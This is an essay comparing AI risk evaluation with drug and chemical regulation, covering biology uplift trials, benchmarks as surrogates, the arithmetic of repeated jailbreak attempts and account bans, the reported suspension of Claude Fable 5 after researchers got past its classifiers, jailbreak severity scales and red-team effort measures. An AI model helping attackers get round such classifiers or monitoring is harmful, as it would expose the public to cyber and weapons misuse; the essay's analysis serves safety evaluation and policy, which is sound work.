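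A trial of 3,000 people will usually miss a harm that affects one in 10,000, so FDA reviewers also look for milder, more frequent harms that predict it. For the liver, they use Hy's law, under which a patient has roughly a one in ten chance of dying or needing a transplant if a drug raises their liver enzymes to at least three times the normal limit and their bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, to more than twice the limit. Three such cases among 3,000 patients therefore suggest that about one patient in 10,000 will die or need a transplant, even if nobody in the trial did. Doctors know the one in ten risk because they have followed many patients with this kind of injury.

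### When there is nothing to count

The worst harms people fear from AI, such as a pandemic started by someone who got help from a model, have not happened. By the rule of three, four years of wide use without such a catastrophe would put the rate below three every four years, which is too high a limit to be reassuring. To get the limit down to one in 1,000 years, the world would have to go 3,000 years without a catastrophe while the models and their users stayed the same. Even if testers observed 3,000 users and saw no dangerous misuse, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 people among 100 million users.

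Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of uncertainty that make counting impossible, and they think AI involves both. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In the second, which John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, people cannot even complete the list. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests conducted before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because the testers had not imagined one.

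Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain why an incomplete list is such a problem for the mathematics. Insurers often model the total loss X over a period *t* as the sum of the losses from each event:

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

N(*t*) is the number of events, and each Z is the size of one loss. To use the formula, an analyst needs to know how large the losses from an event tend to be, which requires knowing what kind of event it is. An analyst who has data only on past AI losses will leave out every kind of catastrophe that has not yet occurred.

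AI differs from medicine here partly because it is newer. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, medicine took more than a century to develop the standard vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let doctors count the harms of drugs. Some AI catastrophes are easy to name. A pandemic started with a model's help is widely discussed, so the uncertainty about it is of Knight's kind. A regulator could require proof about the named harms and rely on monitoring for the rest. Drug regulators do roughly this, and they added damage to embryos to the required tests only after thalidomide. This arrangement is less reassuring when the first unlisted harm might be a catastrophe. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the strictest rule merely because someone can imagine an apocalyptic outcome.

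### A randomized trial in a biology laboratory

Researchers cannot run a trial that ends in a pandemic, so they test whether a model helps people with earlier steps that an attacker would have to complete, and they call the improvement uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the label "human uplift study" because it assumes improvement, which can bias how researchers design and report their work.

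*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a clinical trial of a dangerous capability. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked without instructors on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used by scientists to carry genes into cells.

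The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The trial tested what the models could do for a novice when run without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

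| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task, statistical model | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was well within chance. The last two rows come from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing the results. It pools the evidence from all five tasks and estimates that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. (Two of the intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with AI reached the step more often than the others did.

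### What the trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues conclude that their trial probably rules out an increase of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task for novices using the models of mid-2025. This is useful because many people had expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records to predict the main result. The median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate.

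The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. As a result, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is roughly a doubling when success is rare, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Even if none of the 77 people with models had succeeded, their true success rate could still have been as high as about 4%, by the rule of three.

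The result also applies only to the people and tasks tested. The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. More skilled users would probably have narrowed the elicitation gap. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. The trial doesn't refute this, because its participants were paid volunteers with no such motive and no previous skill.

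A later reanalysis weakens one popular explanation of the result, that novices lacked hands-on skills that text can't teach. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues studied participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had found that 56 participants with access to models asked for the right materials in the DNA task. Many of them had also asked for the wrong materials and used those instead. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They suggest that a new trial might find more uplift, but nobody has run one yet.

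Other uplift studies have people write plans, which is quicker and lets researchers cover weapons that nobody could safely imitate in a laboratory. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some first planned without a model and then revised with one. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had had help. Some plans made with a model received ratings equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. They had fixed in advance what would count as material, much as a drug company agrees with FDA on a trial's measure of success. Even a highly rated plan might not produce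 a weapon, because nobody has tried it and graders can only estimate whether it would work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because no regulator currently uses the results for a "go/no-go" decision. It argues that researchers would learn more by describing how people use the models. Under approval regulation, however, a regulator would have to make that decision, and an underpowered trial would leave it with only the default rule.

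### Can a benchmark stand in for a trial?

Drug companies often measure a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result or physical sign that predicts the outcome patients care about, instead of waiting for deaths or heart attacks. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a drug will prevent strokes, and less virus in the blood as evidence that an HIV drug works. Since 1992, FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company is then supposed to confirm the benefit.

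A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still mislead. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the beats, but 56 of the 730 patients who took them died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. For a surrogate to be good, the outcome also has to change in step when a treatment changes the surrogate.

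The evidence so far shows a wide gap between uplift and models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Benchmarks would otherwise be convenient surrogates for uplift because testers can run them on every new model in days. The Virology Capabilities Test asks 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, leading virologists scored 22% on average on the parts they took, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%. The novices therefore scored only about half as high as the models did alone. When Hong and colleagues gave novices models of a slightly earlier generation to use at a laboratory bench, they could barely detect an advantage.

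Some of this gap may come from the benchmark questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data, because benchmarks that use tidy figures from published papers may miss how ambiguous ordinary results are. Such a benchmark may track uplift better, but only trials can show whether it does.

A low benchmark score is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it's dangerous. If a model can't answer a virologist's questions, it probably can't teach a novice virology, so for years developers could use poor scores to argue that their models were safe enough. According to a personal post by one of the Active Site trial's organisers, published by METR (2026), models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, and a high score doesn't settle the question. The post proposes running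 such trials about every six months to check what the benchmarks mean. Researchers would need several trials, using models with clearly different scores, to see whether, and how steeply, uplift rises with the score. Cardiologists trust blood pressure as a proxy because dozens of trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

Drug regulators have also had to approve treatments for dangers they could not study in people. Researchers may not infect volunteers with anthrax to test a cure, so since 2002 FDA has been able to approve such drugs on evidence from animals under the Animal Rule. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the disease and the drug work, they normally need results in more than one species, and the company must still test the drug's safety in healthy people. The harmless virus in the Active Site trial stands in for a dangerous one, much as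 the animals stand in for people. A regulator could accept it on similar terms, with more than one stand-in and a clear account of which steps a real attacker would find harder or easier.

### Evidence that ages faster than it can be gathered

The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work by four people, and it cost $1.9 million. According to METR, companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. Participants got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, with only a few sessions left. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Developers usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so a trial of this kind cannot be a condition of each release unless they wait longer.

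A Phase 3 drug trial takes up to four years, far longer than a trial of an AI model, but a company may sell the same molecule for decades afterwards. The time needed to gather evidence should be compared with how long the product stays the same. A drug trial is short by that measure, while a trial of a leading AI model lasts longer than the model stays at the frontier. More money can't shorten the AI trial as easily as it might seem, because novices need time to learn and cells need time to grow.

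Flu vaccines are the closest case in medicine. Manufacturers update the strains almost every year as the virus changes, and there is no time for a full trial before winter. FDA lets established manufacturers make the change without a full trial because it can rely on an unchanged production process and long experience with similar vaccines. The equivalent for AI would be a trial on one generation of models and quick tests on the next, with a new trial whenever the quick tests showed too large a change. This requires a benchmark that tracks uplift, and the models may change too much between trials for the earlier results to carry over.

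METR's post accepts a gap of several months between trials only for releases that the developer can partly reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model helps novices more than expected, for example, the developer can tighten its safeguards. The post would not accept this gap for harms so severe that even a few months would be too long.

Some of the evidence stays useful after the models are replaced. The trial showed how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and later trials can use that figure. But even this baseline may become harder to measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, explains that people in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas the control group in an AI trial can use a chatbot at home. Search engines now include AI too. Hong and colleagues blocked these tools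 on the participants' devices, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to using AI occasionally.

### Risks of one in a million

Toxicologists also regulate harms they never observe. FDA and EPA often treat an added lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million as small enough to ignore. By the rule of three, directly confirming that a risk is that small would require three million animals without a single tumour, and some animals get tumours even without exposure. In the 1970s, an American government laboratory used about 24,000 mice to study one carcinogen at doses that would cause cancer in about one extra animal in 100.

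So toxicologists give animals high doses, count the tumours and calculate downward. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in an extra 10% of rats at 10 mg/kg a day. For chemicals that damage DNA, and often where nobody knows how a chemical causes cancer, EPA draws a straight line from a point like this to zero dose and zero extra risk. The slope is 0.1 ÷ 10, or 0.01 for each mg/kg a day, so

one-in-a-million dose = 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001 mg/kg a day

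In practice, assessors start from a cautious estimate of the dose that caused the tumours, which lowers the result further. Nobody can check the result, but regulators accept the line because they have reason to think the true risk at low doses lies on it or below it. EPA says the true risk may be zero.

Estimates of risk at low doses depend heavily on the assumed shape of the dose-response curve. When the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the sweetener saccharin in 1978, estimates based on much the same rat data ranged from less than one extra case of bladder cancer in the United States over 70 years to more than a million, depending on the method of extrapolation. Toxicologists had a convention for extrapolating before they understood how the tumours formed. Researchers later found that the rats' tumours arose from conditions in their urine that people don't share, and in 2000 the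 government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens.

An equivalent for AI would need a quantity to play the part of dose, an observed harm to start from, and an agreed shape for the curve. The success rate of novices in a laboratory is a plausible dose. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be in 2028 if it had to kill at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. Then they asked how the answer would change with the result of a future trial:

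| Success with models in a future trial | Median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These medians fall almost on a straight line, with about 0.2 percentage points of added risk for every ten points of success. The line resembles a dose-response curve, but it plots forecasters' opinions, and those initially varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. They also overestimated the one trial result that could be checked. Parry and colleagues report that after seeing that result, the forecasters agreed more closely and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The revised forecasts are better informed, but they are still not based on any observed outbreak.

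The direction of extrapolation may be the greater difficulty. A toxicologist starts with a dose that plainly causes cancer and works down toward zero, where the added risk must also be zero, so the line is fixed at both ends. Someone assessing AI starts with models that have caused no catastrophe and works up toward more capable ones. A straight line drawn upward from harmless cases could underestimate the risk, which might stay near zero until a model can help with every step of an attack and then jump.

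Toxicologists' idea of acceptable risk doesn't carry over easily to AI either. A 0.3% yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is about 300 expected deaths a year. Spread over 8 billion people, this adds less than three in a million to each person's lifetime risk of death, and EPA often accepts more than that at contaminated sites. Most people would still regard a disaster that kills 100,000 people at once as different from the same number of deaths scattered over centuries, so the limit for AI would have to cover the risk of the event as well as the risk to each individual.

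Carpenter and colleagues suggest getting the missing numbers from insurers. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and separate underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. They would repeat the process as the models changed. The US government already makes insurers estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, but it specifies the attack, so they never have to estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues think that detailed scenarios would also restrain exaggerated fears, because an implausible story is easier to recognise once somebody has to write down each step.

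Hy's law lets reviewers estimate liver failures that they have never seen in a trial, because they know how often a particular warning sign leads to one. Better evidence on AI might come from similar warning signs, such as novices who complete a whole laboratory sequence or real users whom a developer catches working toward a weapon. Researchers can count these cases, but nobody knows how many there would be for each catastrophe. Until there is some basis for that ratio, a regulator could set a cautious one by convention, as toxicologists did with the straight line, and would have to defend it as a convention.

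## Users who try to defeat the safeguards

A warning sign in a drug trial predicts future harm only if future patients resemble those in the trial, which is usually a fair assumption. Patients don't choose whether a drug harms their liver, so statisticians can treat each reaction as a random draw from a population. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from an AI model, however, keeps trying new approaches when earlier ones fail. A test on thousands of ordinary users might find no jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, but it would do little to predict whether someone searching for the rare cases in which the safeguards fail would find one.

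### A hundred attempts at 99%

Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of *k* attempts is 0.99ᵏ, so the chance that it fails at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%

| Attempts | Safeguard stops 99% | Stops 99.9% | Stops 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
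| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The same arithmetic applies to a drug that injures one patient in 100, which has a 63% chance of injuring at least one of 100 patients. But if one patient is injured, the other 99 are still unharmed, whereas an attacker can ignore 99 failures and use the one success.

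Real attempts to defeat a safeguard are not independent. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the safeguard treats the same request the same way each time, sending it 100 times leaves the chance of at least one success near 1%. If the attacker instead learns from each failure, and the chance rises by a tenth of a percentage point each time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99%. Attackers can also share what they learn, so the next person may succeed on the first try, whereas one patient's allergic reaction to a drug does not make the next patient more allergic.

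### What account bans change

Developers can watch for repeated attempts and close the accounts involved. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *b* the chance that a blocked attempt leads to a ban. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × b)

If *s* is 1% and *b* is 10%, an attacker with one account has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed. An attacker with ten accounts has a 62% chance, because each account lasts about 9.2 attempts on average, so ten allow about 92. Bans force the attacker to open a new account about every nine attempts, but they don't make any single attempt less likely to work. Needing new accounts is a serious obstacle only if the developer checks who is opening them.

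American pharmacies use a similar control on cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, which is used to make illegal methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has limited how much each person can buy and required buyers to show identification and sign a log. Methamphetamine producers responded by sending many buyers to many shops.

Monitoring can also catch an attacker who has succeeded with one bypass but still needs more help. Suppose an attack requires five different forbidden answers, and each needs its own bypass. With 100 independent attempts at each, the attacker has a 63.4% chance of getting each answer, so the chance of getting all five is 0.634⁵, or about 10%. If one bypass works for all five, the chance is 63%. Security researchers call a bypass that works for a wide range of forbidden requests a universal jailbreak, and they worry about it far more than about a narrow one.

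### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Anthropic described it in the launch post as "made safe for general use". Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier detected a problem, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

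Anthropic expected testers to find many minor jailbreaks and probably, in time, a universal one. It tried to ensure that only narrow jailbreaks could be developed with little effort, and to detect successful attacks quickly. It also began to keep customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that its staff could investigate those attacks.

Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down and offered no details of the threat.

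At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either version inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply by disabling both for all customers, because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

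### What the government said

David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied this and said that the company had never refused to fix anything.

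*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Lutnick's letter referred to the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, wrote that it gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are compatible if the letter named a danger and a legal ground but included no evidence.

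The fullest statement on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked by a member whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

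The two sides also disagree about what the government knew beforehand. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5. An official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements may be true, since Anthropic had said publicly that it expected jailbreaks. Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify a withdrawal.

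### Weaker models and a new filter

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

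Anthropic's finding concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other tools. It is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass, because a method that works on easy vulnerabilities might also work on difficult ones that only the strongest model can find. According to Fox Business, officials believed that the bypass had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says that it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. A test on hard vulnerabilities could settle the matter. Anthropic says that its staff reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, and that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This would be more reassuring if CAISI had published the results itself.

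Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the company says the answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it does not estimate how often the classifier would stop an attacker who tries others. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead.

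On 26 June, the government let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

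The letter reversed the default rule. Anthropic could sell the model until the afternoon of 12 June, and after that it had to satisfy officials before it could sell again, without a published standard to meet. Under a similar emergency power in American drug law, the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once if there is an imminent hazard to the public, but must then offer the company an expedited hearing. Lutnick used export law instead, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers doubt that he could. Three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The administration's order of 2 June had created only a voluntary scheme for testing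 models before release, though one person told Axios that the letter amounted to licensing.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, but that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to block one. It argued that blocking releases on that basis would force every leading developer to stop releasing new models. The evidence supports at least part of this argument, because AISI's testers have found weaknesses in every system they have examined. A rule that required proof that a model cannot be jailbroken would therefore ban new releases in practice. A workable rule would have to state how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough, and how serious a failure would justify withdrawal.

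### A safety margin for a filter

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". In a later post, Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until the company can better identify trustworthy users |
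| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some false alarms |

The margin covers much of the third group and a little of the fourth. It resembles a toxicologist's uncertainty factor. In both cases, people who don't know exactly where harm begins set the limit well inside the region that seems safe. With an uncertainty factor of 100, a person who takes in twice the reference dose still gets only one-fiftieth of the dose that did no harm to rats. Anthropic similarly argues that Amazon's jailbreak entered the margin but did not reach the dangerous requests beyond it.

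The resemblance weakens when somebody is trying to get past the limit. Anyone who moves from a safe dose to a harmful one has to pass through the margin, but requests to a model don't fall on a single scale, and an attacker may find a harmful request that the classifier mistakes for a plainly benign one. A wider margin makes this harder, but nobody can say by how much. Attackers also adjust to each new filter, whereas rats do not change in response to the uncertainty factor. Anthropic says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch but gives no figure, so an outsider can't recalculate the limit as a toxicologist can.

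Farmers can lose part of a crop when the limit on a pesticide is low, and legitimate users can lose access to the best model's answers when the safety margin is wide. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious (an illustrative figure) and that the classifiers intervene in 5% of sessions. In a million sessions, they would intervene 50,000 times. At most 100 of those interventions would be in malicious sessions, so at least 99.8% would affect harmless users. Many of these users would be security staff looking for flaws in their own systems, and Moussouris told Axios that defenders need this kind of help to keep up with attackers.

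### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about the word "serious", for which the industry had no agreed definition. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the same technique works.
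- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is at level 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would presumably be at level 0.

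Cancer researchers have long used a similar scale for side effects, from grade 1 for mild to grade 5 for death, and regulators will approve a cancer drug that causes a lot of grade 1 nausea. Those grades describe what happened to a patient, so they stay the same when another company releases a more toxic drug. Anthropic's scale instead rates a jailbreak relative to whatever else is available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak today would be at level 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

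Scoring a jailbreak against what public tools already allow is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. As a standard for approval, it could become steadily more permissive, because each powerful tool released to the public lowers the score of jailbreaks in every other model, even if the total danger has grown. A drug company can't excuse a dangerous product by pointing to another one on the market. A regulator that adopted this scale could fix the baseline at a chosen date and change it only by an explicit decision.

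Any scale also depends on people reporting what they find, much as the FDA depends on reports of side effects. Anthropic now accepts reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, without requiring a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* welcomes this but notes that the programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. It adds that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

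### Safeguards measured in expert hours

If every safeguard eventually fails, a regulator could ask how much work it takes to make one fail. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes this way. A safe rated TL-30 has resisted skilled testers with ordinary tools for 30 minutes of working time. A longer attack might still open it, so the buyer is supposed to combine it with an alarm and a guard who will arrive within half an hour.

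The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already collects comparable figures for AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models that came out six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the one with the stronger safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The 40-fold ratio is probably more dependable than the times, because some of the difference in skill between testers and attackers cancels out when one institute tests both models. AISI also found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between models, so the improvement is not general.

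If testers work for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that the rate of discovery is below 3 per 1,000 hours. This assumes that discoveries come at a steady rate and that attackers are no better than the testers. Even so, if the true rate were at that limit, 1,000 attackers who each spent one hour would together find about three universal jailbreaks, and the rest could use any that became public. The regulator therefore has to compare the testing effort with the combined effort of everyone who might attack the model, and consider how quickly the developer would notice a successful attack.

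Like capability scores, the hours would mean little without details of the testers' skill, tools and knowledge of the safeguards. Attackers may increasingly use AI systems to search for jailbreaks, which would make cost in money a better measure than time. The result also applies only to the safeguards the testers attacked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. Under approval regulation, OpenAI would have had to fix the problem and submit the final version for testing before selling the product.

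### OxyContin after 2010

Drug regulators have dealt with people who set out to defeat a safeguard, most notably with opioid painkillers. In 1996, Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a tablet that released a large dose of oxycodone over about 12 hours. FDA allowed the label to say that slow absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. People soon learned to crush the tablets and take the whole dose at once. The trials had provided little evidence of this risk because their participants were patients in pain who swallowed the tablets as instructed.

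In August 2010, Purdue replaced the OxyContin tablet with one much harder to crush or dissolve. FDA later issued guidance on how companies can support a claim that a product is "abuse-deterrent". Laboratory staff try to break down the product by physical and chemical means. In controlled trials, experienced recreational drug users then rate how much they like the tampered product. Once the product is on sale, the company studies how much people abuse it. These tests are the nearest thing in drug law to red-teaming, and FDA already accepts a relative standard of proof for them. It does not expect the product to be impossible to abuse, and the tests mostly compare it with a version that lacks the protection.

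After OxyContin was replaced in 2010 with a tablet that was harder to crush, people injected and snorted it less, but many switched to heroin. Deaths involving heroin in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to almost 13,000 in 2015. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change, and rose more in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that each opioid death the new tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found a similar pattern across states, with larger increases where more people had misused OxyContin before. It is less certain how much of the rise the new tablet caused, because heroin was becoming easier to obtain and the authorities were closing clinics that sold prescriptions around the same time. FDA advisers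 who reviewed the evidence in 2020 mostly accepted that the tablet had reduced snorting and injecting, but not that it had reduced overdoses.

A laboratory test of the tablet could not have revealed this harm, because it came from a different drug. Likewise, proving that an AI model resists jailbreaks does not show where the blocked users will go. The outcome is probably better for AI in one respect, because an attacker who gives up on the most capable model will usually have to use a weaker one, whereas heroin was more dangerous than the tablets it replaced. The safeguard still reduces harm as long as the alternatives remain weaker. But it is worse for legitimate users. Patients in pain got the same relief from the new OxyContin, while a security engineer whose request triggers a false alarm gets a weaker model's answer.

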